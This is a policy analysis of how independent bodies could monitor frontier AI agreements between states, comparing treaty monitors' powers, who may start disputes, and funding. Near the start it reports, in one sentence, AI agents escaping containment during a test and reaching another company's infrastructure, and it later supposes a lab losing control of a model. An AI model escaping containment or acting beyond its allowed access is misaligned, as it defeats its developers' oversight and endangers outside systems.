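# Independent Monitoring Bodies for Frontier AI Agreements: Powers, Access to Disputes and Funding

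## What monitoring bodies do, and the AI agreements they would watch

An independent monitoring body is an organisation that gathers and assesses facts about whether governments keep an agreement with one another. Treaties on nuclear material, chemical weapons and labour rights have such bodies, some of them decades old. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, has no monitor with a long record. Governments that want one must decide what it may inspect and publish, whether its findings can start a dispute, and who will pay for it without gaining influence over it.

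Pressure for such a body grew during 2026. In July, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a test at OpenAI and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, the leaders of Norway and Finland called for an international institution to oversee frontier AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, likened it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is useful but loose, because "oversight" covers several jobs that an AI agreement might well give to different bodies.

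### Four jobs

Scientific assessment establishes what current AI systems can do, which risks the evidence supports, and how fast things are changing. It examines the technology in general, not any particular government. The UN's scientific panel on AI has this job. Its 40 experts assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact under the resolution described in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

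A body that monitors compliance assesses one party at a time. A party is a state, or a union of states such as the EU, that has joined the agreement. The monitor reads the party's reports, asks it questions, collects evidence from other sources and says whether the party has done what it promised.

Technical verification is narrower. Inspectors or instruments check a party's declaration against physical or digital evidence and produce a measurement, such as the number of chips at a site and the days they ran.

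Dispute settlement starts when someone complains. A dispute panel, usually a few people appointed for that case, hears the complaint and rules on whether a party has broken the agreement.

Writing technical standards is another task, often confused with these. When Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September, he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for standards and to the IAEA for verification. Biometric Update treats the two as separate jobs for different institutions, because a standard can define what evidence an AI system must leave behind, but governments still have to decide who inspects that evidence and what penalty follows a failure.

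There are reasons to keep these jobs separate even where one agency could do them all. An inspector who also rules on whether a breach occurred is judging their own work. If a scientific panel accused a state of a breach, that state's laboratories would soon be less willing to share data with the panel.

### An undeclared training run, from first sign to consequence

Suppose the parties to an agreement have promised to declare every large training run in advance. A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a developer turns data into a model, and "large" would mean above a fixed amount of computation. The parties would need scientific assessment before any breach, to advise them where to set that threshold and when to move it as training methods improve.

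Suppose a satellite image shows new cooling equipment at a data centre in State A, and the local grid has recorded heavy, very steady demand there for two months. An employee also writes to the monitoring body. State A has declared nothing for the site. The body monitors compliance by checking these signs against State A's declarations and asking it for an explanation. Many suspicions would end at this stage, since a data centre also draws heavy power when it serves customers with a finished model, and State A may be able to show that this explains the demand.

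If the explanation does not convince the monitoring body, inspectors would have to visit the site to see how many chips it holds, how the operator has connected them and what records the machines kept of their work. From these they could try to estimate how much computation went into a single model. This step, called verification, depends on a right of entry that State A granted when it joined. Without that right, the monitoring body could not check whether its suspicion or the denial was correct. Even with it, verification may be hard. A War on the Rocks (2026) analysis of US-Chinese talks on AI lists the difficulty of detecting cheating, and states' unwillingness to disclose what they can do, among the main obstacles to arms control for a technology with both civilian and military uses.

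Suppose the inspectors find a training run well above the declaration threshold. The monitoring body compares the measurement with the agreement's text and reports that State A trained a model it had a duty to declare. State B's intelligence service may have known this for months, but other governments had little reason to take its word, and the service may not have wanted to reveal how it knew. Those governments can act on the monitoring body's finding because the body belongs to neither side.

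State A can still contest the report. It might say that it carried out four runs, each below the threshold, and that the agreement counts runs separately. Measurement can't settle this, because the dispute is over what the parties agreed. So State B files a complaint, and a dispute panel hears both sides and rules. The monitoring body can file the complaint itself only if it holds the trigger, the legal right to start a review or a dispute. Otherwise it has to wait for a state that is willing to file.

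The other parties then decide how to respond. They may withdraw some benefit of the agreement from State A, or accept a late declaration and take no further action. Scientific assessors could help again here by advising how dangerous a model of that size is likely to be, which affects how hard the other parties should press State A. Their advice would not bear on whether State A had broken the agreement.

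### Four kinds of independence

The report on State A will carry little weight if other governments suspect that somebody distorted it. Spark Street Advisors, a public-health think tank, addressed this in *Independent Monitoring for the Pandemic Agreement* (2023), a policy brief on a committee that would check states' reports under a pandemic treaty. The brief divides independence into four kinds.

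Technical independence is the power to collect whatever information the work requires and to use outside sources to verify what states report. A monitor loses it when a state cuts off access to that information. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for exchanging military data. War on the Rocks cites this as an example of how easily a state can abandon a voluntary measure.

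Operational independence means that the body makes its own recommendations and controls its own operations, research and communications. The body would lose this independence if State A's foreign ministry could delay the report on the training run until after a summit, even if no one changed the inspectors' figures.

Political independence is protection from influence by countries, organisations and other interested groups. Committee members who hope for a second term, for example, have a reason to be lenient with the governments whose votes they need. Spark Street Advisors therefore proposes single six-year terms.

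The brief defines a financially independent body as one that is kept separate from its donors and has a steady income from assessed contributions, which are payments each member owes under a fixed formula. No donor can reserve its money for a chosen purpose. A body loses this independence when a large contributor can threaten to cut its income after an unwelcome finding. The brief's own committee would be exposed to such threats, because the treaty members whose reports it checks would also approve its budget every year.

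### What the United States and China have agreed

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China, which host most frontier AI developers, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' official wordings, which are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government writes "AI".

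InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was still not operational and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the matter with Vice Premier He Lifeng, said they would use the November talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and to share ways of testing advanced systems.

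War on the Rocks classes all this as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation, without verification or enforcement. An earlier example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. A hotline helps when both governments want to avoid a misunderstanding, but is of little help when one of them wants to hide something.

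The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Until they do, a monitor would have no definite standard to judge their conduct by.

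Nor would the undeclared training run be a breach of any of these arrangements. Neither country has promised the other to declare one.

### The calls for an institution

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* is the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, published on 21 September. Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

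*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. More important for a monitor's prospects, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker his own global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

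The Call is not binding. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and governments would have to negotiate both, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains. Of the four jobs, the proposed institution would clearly cover only verification, and "enable" could mean either international inspectors or shared methods that each country applies to its own companies. The text does not mention findings on whether a particular state has complied, or any means of settling disputes.

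On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration for both states and companies. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results" and commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The first signatories were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

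Soon afterwards the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. If governments adopted this condition, it would be the closest thing to a sanction in any of these texts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed the summit by asking member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, whose aim he described as a common foundation for AI safety. Because he asked only for discussions, there is no obligation yet for a monitor to watch.

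### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone furthest in founding an institution. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Kazakhstan's president also signed the Call for Control two months later, so a government can evidently support both initiatives.

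China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It also aims to widen access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The ministry's account mentions no inspections, compliance reviews or dispute procedure. On that description, the organisation is a forum for cooperation and development, which may be what many of its members want. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres, who attended the ceremony, told the conference that opened the next day that every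 nation needs a seat at the table.

### The UN vote of November 2026

The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance in late November by 79 votes to 57. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), drawing on the news agency TASS, reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), drawing on the UN's press release, reports 47. The higher figure looks right because it brings the total to 183 countries, the same as in a vote on sand and dust storms that the committee reported alongside it. The Assembly is due to consider the draft in plenary in December.

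The draft supports the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, affirms a central UN role in discussing AI, and leaves out military uses. It also warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI. China, India and Brazil voted for the draft. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly begun, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural.

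The vote shows that governments disagree about who should lead UN work on AI, and the same dispute would arise in UN talks on any proposed monitoring body. The 57 votes against do not show opposition to international oversight. The draft would not have created a monitor, and Norway voted no two months after its prime minister had launched the Call for Control.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand on oversight

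The US government rejects the idea of global AI governance. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at a Security Council meeting on 23 September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In February, the United States and Paraguay alone had voted against the UN's scientific panel. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to the opaque way its members had been chosen. On this view, the United States should not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might sway. Washington does make AI agreements with partners it picks. In November it signed a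 declaration on securing AI supply chains with nine of them, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, and the incident channel shows that it will deal with Beijing directly.

China supports a UN role and says it wants limits. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called in the Security Council for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, and said the opposing view served certain major powers that wanted to keep their technological lead through monopoly. VOA reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked about the American supply-chain declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Xi told the White House audience in September that AI must always stay under human control.

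China's stated positions are much more favourable to international oversight than those of the United States. But supporting the UN in general terms commits a government to far less than letting inspectors into its data centres. Neither country has signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call, the two declarations that mention verification.

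## What treaty texts let monitors do, and who may start a dispute

Governments that agree on an AI monitor will have to write its powers into a treaty, and they are likely to borrow from clauses that already govern other monitors. The most important points in those clauses are who appoints the members, what information the monitor can demand, whether it can publish without a government's consent, who may start a dispute, and what must happen after a finding.

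These arrangements differ most in who may start a dispute, and they are listed here from the least access to disputes to the most. WTO governments have ruled out using a review's findings for enforcement. The advisory groups in EU trade agreements may comment on a dispute, but only a government can start one. The North American environmental commission takes complaints from the public, and governments then vote on whether it may investigate them. The US Congress created a board to monitor Mexico's labour reform, and American officials must respond to its findings. Under the Aarhus Convention and the Montreal Protocol, a citizen or the treaty's secretariat can start a review without a government's request.

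### The WTO: published reviews that nobody may enforce

The World Trade Organization (WTO) regularly reviews each member's whole trade policy. Under the annex that created these reviews, the *Trade Policy Review Mechanism*, the member writes one report and the WTO Secretariat writes another on its own responsibility. The Secretariat uses the information it already has and whatever the member supplies. It should ask the member for clarification, but it cannot force an answer. WTO members then discuss both reports, and the WTO publishes the reports and the minutes promptly after the review. The government under review has no right to stop publication.

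Third World Network, a campaign group that follows trade talks, reported that a 2017 amendment lengthened the intervals between reviews. The four largest traders now face a review every three years instead of two, the next 16 every five years, and most others every seven.

The Secretariat can therefore write and publish quite freely. In exchange, the members agreed in the annex's first paragraph that they did not intend the reviews as "a basis for the enforcement of specific obligations" or for dispute settlement.

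Dispute panels have applied that sentence strictly. The WTO's index of rulings on the paragraph, current to December 2024, lists two cases in which a complainant tried to use a Secretariat report against the government it described. Brazil, arguing that Canada subsidised its regional aircraft industry, cited a Secretariat statement that a Canadian programme guaranteed exports too risky for private lenders. The panel gave the statement no weight, and then found that Brazil had offered no evidence that the programme helped the industry. In the other case, Argentina cited a Secretariat report that Chile's price band system worked as a variable levy, an import charge that moves with prices, and the panel disregarded the report.

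Panels have allowed other uses. One panel consulted review reports on several countries to show that governments treat gambling as a question of public morals. Another let Russia quote Ukraine's review to identify the emergency Russia meant. Nobody in either case used a report to prove that the reviewed government had broken a rule.

The rest of the WTO's monitoring follows the same pattern. The WTO states that its report on trade measures from October 2024 to October 2025 has no legal effect on members' rights and obligations. WTO committees also monitor how members apply particular agreements, but according to METI, Japan's trade ministry, the committees cannot oblige a government to correct anything. The governments concerned either decide on corrections themselves or go to dispute settlement.

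In an AI agreement, a clause like the WTO's would let the monitor publish a report on State A's undeclared training run, but State B would have to prove the run again from its own evidence, without any right to enter the data centre. That burden is tolerable in a tariff dispute, because governments publish tariffs in their own laws, but State B could lose a case over a hidden training run because of it.

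### EU trade agreements: advice from civil society

Since the EU's 2011 agreement with South Korea, every EU chapter on trade and sustainable development has set up a Domestic Advisory Group (DAG) for each party, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Domestic Advisory Groups in EU Trade Agreements*. These chapters contain mainly labour and environmental commitments. A DAG brings together business, union and other civil society members to advise on the agreement. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Summary report 2026 All DAGs meeting* describes the groups as an integral part of how the EU implements and monitors its trade agreements, but their legal powers are smaller than that description suggests.

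The two domestic advisory groups under the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement have an unusually wide remit. The European Economic and Social Committee's *The EU Domestic Advisory Group under the EU-UK TCA* explains that the EU's group advises on the whole agreement, while earlier EU groups advised only on trade and sustainable development. Civil society organisations hold 24 of the group's 30 seats, and the Committee, an EU advisory body, holds the other six.

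Under the rules of procedure of the UK Domestic Advisory Group (2022), the government chooses the members, although each member organisation must be independent of it. The government also pays for the group's secretariat and can remove an organisation that breaks the rules. Officials may attend meetings but have no part in the group's decisions. The group publishes its opinions unless it decides that a matter should be confidential. It has no right to demand documents. The government promises to keep the group informed and to "consider and aim to respond to" its views, but this does not oblige the government to reply.

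Only the EU or the UK can start a dispute. If one of them thinks the other has broken a labour or environmental commitment, it asks for consultations, during which each government may seek its own DAG's views. Ninety days after that request, the complaining side can ask for a panel of three experts. If the panel finds a breach, the losing government has 105 days from the report to tell its DAG what it will do. The DAG can then send observations to the joint committee handling the follow-up. The losing government need not follow the panel's recommendations, but if the breach concerns labour, social, environmental or climate standards, the other side may be able to apply temporary remedies. A DAG can't challenge its government's inaction in court because, with limited exceptions, Article 5 of the *EU - United Kingdom Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (2020) creates no rights for private persons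 and keeps the agreement out of domestic courts.

Other EU agreements give advisory groups a similar role. Under *Article 23.10 Panel of Experts CETA*, from the EU's agreement with Canada, governments inform their advisory groups after a panel report, and the groups may comment on the follow-up. The EU-Australia text, in DFAT's *A-EU FTA Chapter 24 Dispute Settlement*, lets a government seek its advisory group's views during consultations. A footnote makes those views confidential, as the consultations are, so a group that warned its government of a breach at this stage could be unable to tell the public that it had.

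DAGs on the EU side can also press for action by complaining to the Single Entry Point, a team in the European Commission's trade department under its Chief Trade Enforcement Officer (European Commission, *Single Entry Point*). The team takes complaints about other countries' trade barriers and breaches of sustainability commitments. Under the Commission's *Operating guidelines for the Single Entry Point and complaints mechanism* (2023), EU member states, companies, unions, EU-based campaign groups, EU citizens and residents, and EU DAGs may file complaints about sustainability breaches.

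A case team checks the evidence, may ask the complainant for more, and reports the result of its preliminary assessment. The Commission keeps the complaint and the complainant's identity confidential. If it concludes there may be a breach, it publishes the main facts without revealing how it learned of them. It may then use diplomacy, dispute settlement or measures of its own, and it has no deadline.

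The Commission ranks cases by the strength of their legal basis, the seriousness of the breach and the likelihood of resolving the issue. The last criterion is sensible for a small team with many cases, but it means that a complaint against a powerful and stubborn government may wait behind easier ones. The complaint route covers only the conduct of other countries, so an EU group cannot use it to complain about the EU.

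### The North American environmental commission: complaints that need governments' votes

Canada, Mexico and the United States set up the Commission for Environmental Cooperation in 1994, alongside their free trade agreement. It has a Secretariat of professional staff and a governing Council of the three countries' environment ministers or their equivalents (Commission for Environmental Cooperation, 2002). The Council chooses the Secretariat's director. The three governments fund the commission equally.

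Members of the public can complain to the Secretariat that a government is failing to enforce its own environmental law. This can lead to a factual record, a published account of the facts that makes no ruling on breach. Since July 2020 the procedure has come under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *The SEM Process in North America and Relevant Agreements* (2023) sets out the steps:

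1. A national, permanent resident or organisation of one of the three countries files a submission.
2. The Secretariat takes up to 30 days to check it against the treaty's criteria and to decide whether it merits a response. If it needs changes, the submitter has 60 days to revise it.
3. The government concerned has up to 60 days to respond. If a court or agency is already dealing with the matter, the process may end here.
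4. The Secretariat takes up to 60 days to decide whether the facts warrant a factual record. If they do, it gives its reasons to the Council.
5. The Council votes. Unless at least two of its three members instruct the Secretariat to go ahead, the process ends.
6. The Secretariat drafts the record within 120 days, and the governments have 30 days to comment on the draft.
7. The Secretariat publishes the final record, unless at least two Council members instruct it not to.

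The minister of the accused country also votes. Under the *Agreement on Environmental Cooperation*, which now governs the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, the Council normally decides by consensus, which would give the accused government a veto. The two-out-of-three rule removes that veto, but two governments can still stop an investigation that the professional staff think the facts justify, and they might do so because each expects a similar complaint about itself.

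The *North American Agreement on Environmental Cooperation*, which governed the procedure until 2020, required the same two-thirds vote to prepare a record but had a different rule on publication. The Council "may, by a two-thirds vote", publish a record, so a finished one stayed private unless two of the three ministers voted to release it. Now a record is published unless two ministers instruct otherwise. The old and new rules give the same result when all three ministers vote yes or no. But if one abstains and the other two split, or if the Council does nothing, a record that would once have stayed private is now published.

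The old procedure was also slow. Under the Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Guidelines for Submissions on Enforcement Matters* (2013), the Secretariat had 180 working days to draft a record, and a case that reached publication would normally take two and a half years.

The Secretariat could draw evidence from public information, campaign groups and independent experts. Governments had to supply the information it asked for, including enforcement data, in accordance with their own laws. A government that thought a request excessive could take it to the Council, which could narrow the request by a two-thirds vote. A government that refused a request had to give its reasons in writing.

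The resulting factual record is deliberately modest. According to the guidelines, it contains no conclusions or recommendations, leaves readers to judge for themselves, and cannot oblige a government to act. But nothing in the 1994 agreement stopped another government from starting a dispute after reading a record, whereas the WTO's annex effectively prevents this.

Starting that dispute was hard, even for a government. It had to allege a "persistent pattern of failure" to enforce the law and hold consultations, normally for 60 days. It could then call a special session of the Council and, after another 60 days, ask for an arbitral panel. The Council could convene the panel only by a two-thirds vote, and only if the failure involved businesses that traded across the borders or competed with those that did. The accused country's minister was unlikely to vote for a panel, so the complainant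 needed the third country's support. The panel's final report became public automatically, and a reconvened panel could impose a financial penalty.

Under the USMCA, environmental disputes go through the agreement's general dispute chapter and have no panel system of their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA*. After a factual record is prepared, a committee of the three governments can suggest cooperative projects, and the parties give updates, according to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *SEM Process under CUSMA/USMCA*.

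US law goes further by requiring a committee of US agencies to review each factual record within 30 days of its completion, according to the provision reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§4713 Monitoring Actions* (2026). If the committee finds that the country concerned has broken its environmental obligations, it may request enforcement. If it decides not to, it must justify that decision to Congress within 30 days. A record that contains no conclusions can still lead to a dispute, because US officials have to draw their own.

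### The Independent Mexico Labor Expert Board: a monitor appointed by one side

When Congress approved the USMCA, it created a board to monitor Mexico's labour reform and its compliance with the agreement's labour obligations. The United States pays for the board, and Mexico has no part in choosing its twelve members. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, an American labour advisory committee appoints four members, and House and Senate leaders appoint the other eight, four through the majority side and four through the minority.

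The board sends a yearly report to Congress and to the Interagency Labor Committee, a group of US government departments. The report assesses Mexico's reform and how well Mexico enforces its labour law. It may also include a determination that Mexico is not complying. The Code's sections on the board give it no right to demand anything from the Mexican government, but the committee can ask Mexico for information and coordinate visits.

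American officials can decline to start a dispute after the board finds non-compliance, but they must explain why in writing. If the Interagency Labor Committee disagrees with the finding, it has to give its reasons in its next report to Congress and offer an oral briefing. If it agrees, it must recommend that the US Trade Representative begin enforcement under another part of the U.S. Code. The Trade Representative then has 60 days to decide, and must report the reasons to Congress if the decision is not to act.

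A complaint about a single factory can oblige US officials to do more than a finding by the board can. The USMCA has a rapid response procedure for workplaces that deny workers their rights to organise. Anyone with a complaint can petition the Interagency Labor Committee, which has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and credible. If the committee decides that it is, the Trade Representative must ask for a review of the workplace. The board's findings concern a whole country, and Congress left the Trade Representative free to decide whether to act on country-level problems.

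The board has two weaknesses as a model for an AI agreement. First, some members dissented in its 2021 report, agreeing with the main conclusions but arguing that the board had no legal authority to make wide-ranging recommendations (Congressional Research Service, 2022). A vague mandate gives critics an easy reason to ignore a monitor's recommendations. Second, the board reports for six years from January 2020, and for four more only if it finds that Mexico is not fully in compliance and a majority votes to extend. Because the board can continue only by finding fault, the accused government has grounds for suspicion, although new members would serve the extension, which reduces the current members' personal incentive to find fault.

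If the United States created such a board to monitor China's AI commitments, China would have no reason to accept its findings, even if the board were expert and honest. The board could make the US government respond to evidence, which is a narrower job than convincing other governments.

### Aarhus and Montreal: reviews that no government has to start

The Aarhus Convention gives the public rights to environmental information, to a say in environmental decisions and to a remedy in court. Its parties set up a compliance committee in 2002. The committee now has nine members, who serve as individuals. Governments and environmental organisations can nominate candidates, and the Meeting of the Parties, where all the member governments sit, elects the members.

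Members of the public can complain to this committee about a government without any other government's permission. A state could opt out of public complaints, but for no more than four years. The committee rejects anonymous or manifestly unreasonable complaints, though people who fear persecution or harassment can ask it to keep their identity secret. It also considers whether the complainant could have used domestic courts. The government then has up to five months to respond. The committee may ask the government for more information, but needs the government's consent to gather evidence on its territory.

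The committee publishes its findings on whether the government has complied. The Meeting of the Parties then decides whether to make recommendations, declare the party in non-compliance, issue a caution, or suspend its special rights and privileges under the convention. Between meetings, the committee can make some recommendations if the government agrees.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its own secretariat start a compliance case. Governments report their production and consumption of these chemicals to the secretariat every year. If the secretariat sees a possible breach in the reports, it can ask the government to explain. If the government does not answer within three months, or the two cannot settle the matter, the secretariat must report it to the Meeting of the Parties and inform the Implementation Committee. The committee, which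 consists of ten governments elected by the parties, must then consider the case. A government can also report its own difficulties. The parties may respond with financial or technical assistance, a caution, or the suspension of rights under the treaty.

The Montreal procedure is attractive for State A's undeclared training run because no rival government would need to accuse State A, and the monitor could put its concern on the agenda without a vote. The EU AI Act gives its scientific panel a related power, to send alerts about AI models to the Commission. But the Montreal procedure depends on figures from governments. A secretariat can notice a missing report or an odd total. If State A leaves one site out of otherwise consistent declarations, however, the monitor would need satellite images, whistleblowers or inspections before it had anything to refer.

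A citizen or the secretariat can force a review of a government's conduct, and the other governments then decide collectively how to respond. This review is separate from a legal dispute between states, which only governments can start under both treaties.

### The powers compared

| Body | Who appoints the members | Information it can demand | Can it publish without consent? | Who holds the trigger | What must follow a finding |
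|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO Trade Policy Review | The Secretariat's own staff write the report; all members discuss it | Regular reports from each member | Yes | Governments only, and they cannot use the review to prove a breach | Ministers take note |
| UK advisory group (EU-UK agreement) | The British government | None | Yes | The EU or the UK | The government considers its views and aims to respond |
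| EU Single Entry Point | The European Commission, from its staff | None from foreign governments | Yes, a summary of the facts | The public can complain; the Commission decides whether to act | No fixed step |
| North American environmental commission | The three ministers choose the Secretariat's director | Enforcement data, within national law and limits set by ministers (1994 text) | 1994: only if two of three ministers vote for it. USMCA: yes, unless two object | The public can complain; two ministers must approve a factual record; only governments start disputes | Updates from governments under the USMCA; a US review within 30 days under US law |
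| Independent Mexico Labor Expert Board | US congressional leaders and a US labour committee | None from Mexico | No rule; it reports to Congress | The US Trade Representative | US officials recommend enforcement or explain their disagreement to Congress |
| Aarhus compliance committee | The parties elect individuals | Answers from governments; visits need consent | Yes | The public, a government or the secretariat, for a review | The Meeting of the Parties considers it |
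| Montreal Implementation Committee | The parties elect ten governments | Yearly data and explanations; visits need an invitation | Yes, without confidential material | A government or the secretariat, for a review | The Meeting of the Parties considers it |

A body that is independent in one respect is often weak in another. The WTO Secretariat can publish freely, but no panel will use its report to prove a breach. The Mexico board can trigger action by American officials, but one government's politicians choose all its members. None of these bodies can enter a country against the government's will, which an AI monitor might need to do.

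Treaty texts don't show whether anyone uses the powers in them. The EU-UK agreement required a joint committee to list potential panellists at its first meeting after the agreement took effect in May 2021. The Trade Specialised Committee's *Decision No 1/2026* (2026) established a list of 18 people on 30 June 2026 and mentions no earlier one. People do use some of the public routes. The Single Entry Point had received more than 130 complaints by 2024, according to the European Commission's *Implementation and Enforcement of EU Trade Policy* (2024). Solano's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* counted 116 submissions to the North American commission.

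### Should monitoring and disputes stay apart?

The argument for separation starts from the claim that officials will disclose less if a rival can use their words as evidence. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, reasoned similarly in a case between the EU, the United States and Canada. It reversed a panel's finding that a government's remarks in the WTO's dispute settlement meetings could count as a formal determination that another member was breaking the rules, partly because it feared a "chilling" effect on what governments would say. The ruling supports the claim about disclosure only by analogy, because those remarks were criticisms of other countries, made in a different forum from the trade reviews. The Appellate Body also cited no evidence that governments had become less candid.

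The worry is real but limited for an AI agreement. Candour matters when a government chooses what to reveal, such as when it volunteers that one of its laboratories briefly lost control of a model. It matters much less when inspectors have a right to enter and count chips. Negotiators could bar the use of voluntary incident reports in disputes and still allow the use of inspection results. A bar on using anything the monitor learns, like the WTO's, would also protect State A when it tries to conceal something.

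A related argument is that governments cooperate more readily with a body that helps them than with one that accuses them, and many breaches do come from weak administration rather than bad faith. The guidelines for the North American submissions process separate it from accusation, at least on paper, by calling it a "non-adversarial" way of finding facts and not a means of resolving disputes. But Montreal's parties put assistance and the threat of suspension into the same procedure and let the secretariat refer cases to it, so one treaty can evidently serve both purposes. Altamimi (2018) examined WTO compliance through accession, dispute settlement and trade reviews, and also found a strong link between transparency and enforcement. If that is right, the WTO's annex separates the two less completely than its wording suggests.

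Secrecy is the hardest of these objections to answer for AI. In a dispute, each side normally sees the evidence against it and can challenge it. But the records of a training run could reveal how a developer builds its models, and State A would never let State B read them. The monitor could give a dispute panel its measurement and withhold the underlying records, much as Montreal's committee leaves confidential material out of its public reports. State A could still contest the measurement, because it holds the records. But if the monitor cleared State A, State B would have to accept the result on trust without the records, and a government that suspects a secret weapons programme may refuse.

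Those who want monitors to be able to start disputes argue that a state may know of a breach and stay silent because it needs the offender's help elsewhere, wants to protect an intelligence source, or fears a complaint about its own conduct. Only a few countries can train frontier models, so there might be nobody outside that group with both the evidence and the confidence to complain. A monitor that could start a dispute itself would not have to wait for a state to do so.

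One objection is that a monitor able to start disputes becomes a prosecutor, and that governments will then treat its staff as opponents. The Montreal Protocol largely avoids this because its secretariat refers problems and leaves the judgment to others. Another objection is that letting anyone file complaints attracts weak or malicious ones. Staff can filter these with criteria like those in the 1994 North American text. Submitters had to supply enough information for a review and show that they had already raised the matter with the authorities. The submission also had to appear to aim at enforcement rather than at "harassing industry".

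The most serious objection to letting any citizen start a review is that the strongest states won't join. The US government already rejects global governance of AI, and it is difficult to imagine the United States or China accepting a treaty that exposed its laboratories to such reviews. If neither joined, most frontier AI would go unmonitored, however well the treaty's procedure for starting reviews was designed.

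Governments might find it easier to accept a version modelled on the duty to explain in US labour law. They would still decide whether to start a dispute, but each would have to respond to a finding by the monitor within a fixed time, say 60 days, and give reasons if it chose to do nothing. In the Mexican case those reasons go to Congress, because the United States alone made the rule. In an AI treaty they would have to go to all the parties, and preferably to the public, since a government that has to explain itself only to its own legislature can comply without telling anyone else why it did not act.

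## What happened when trade monitors reported violations

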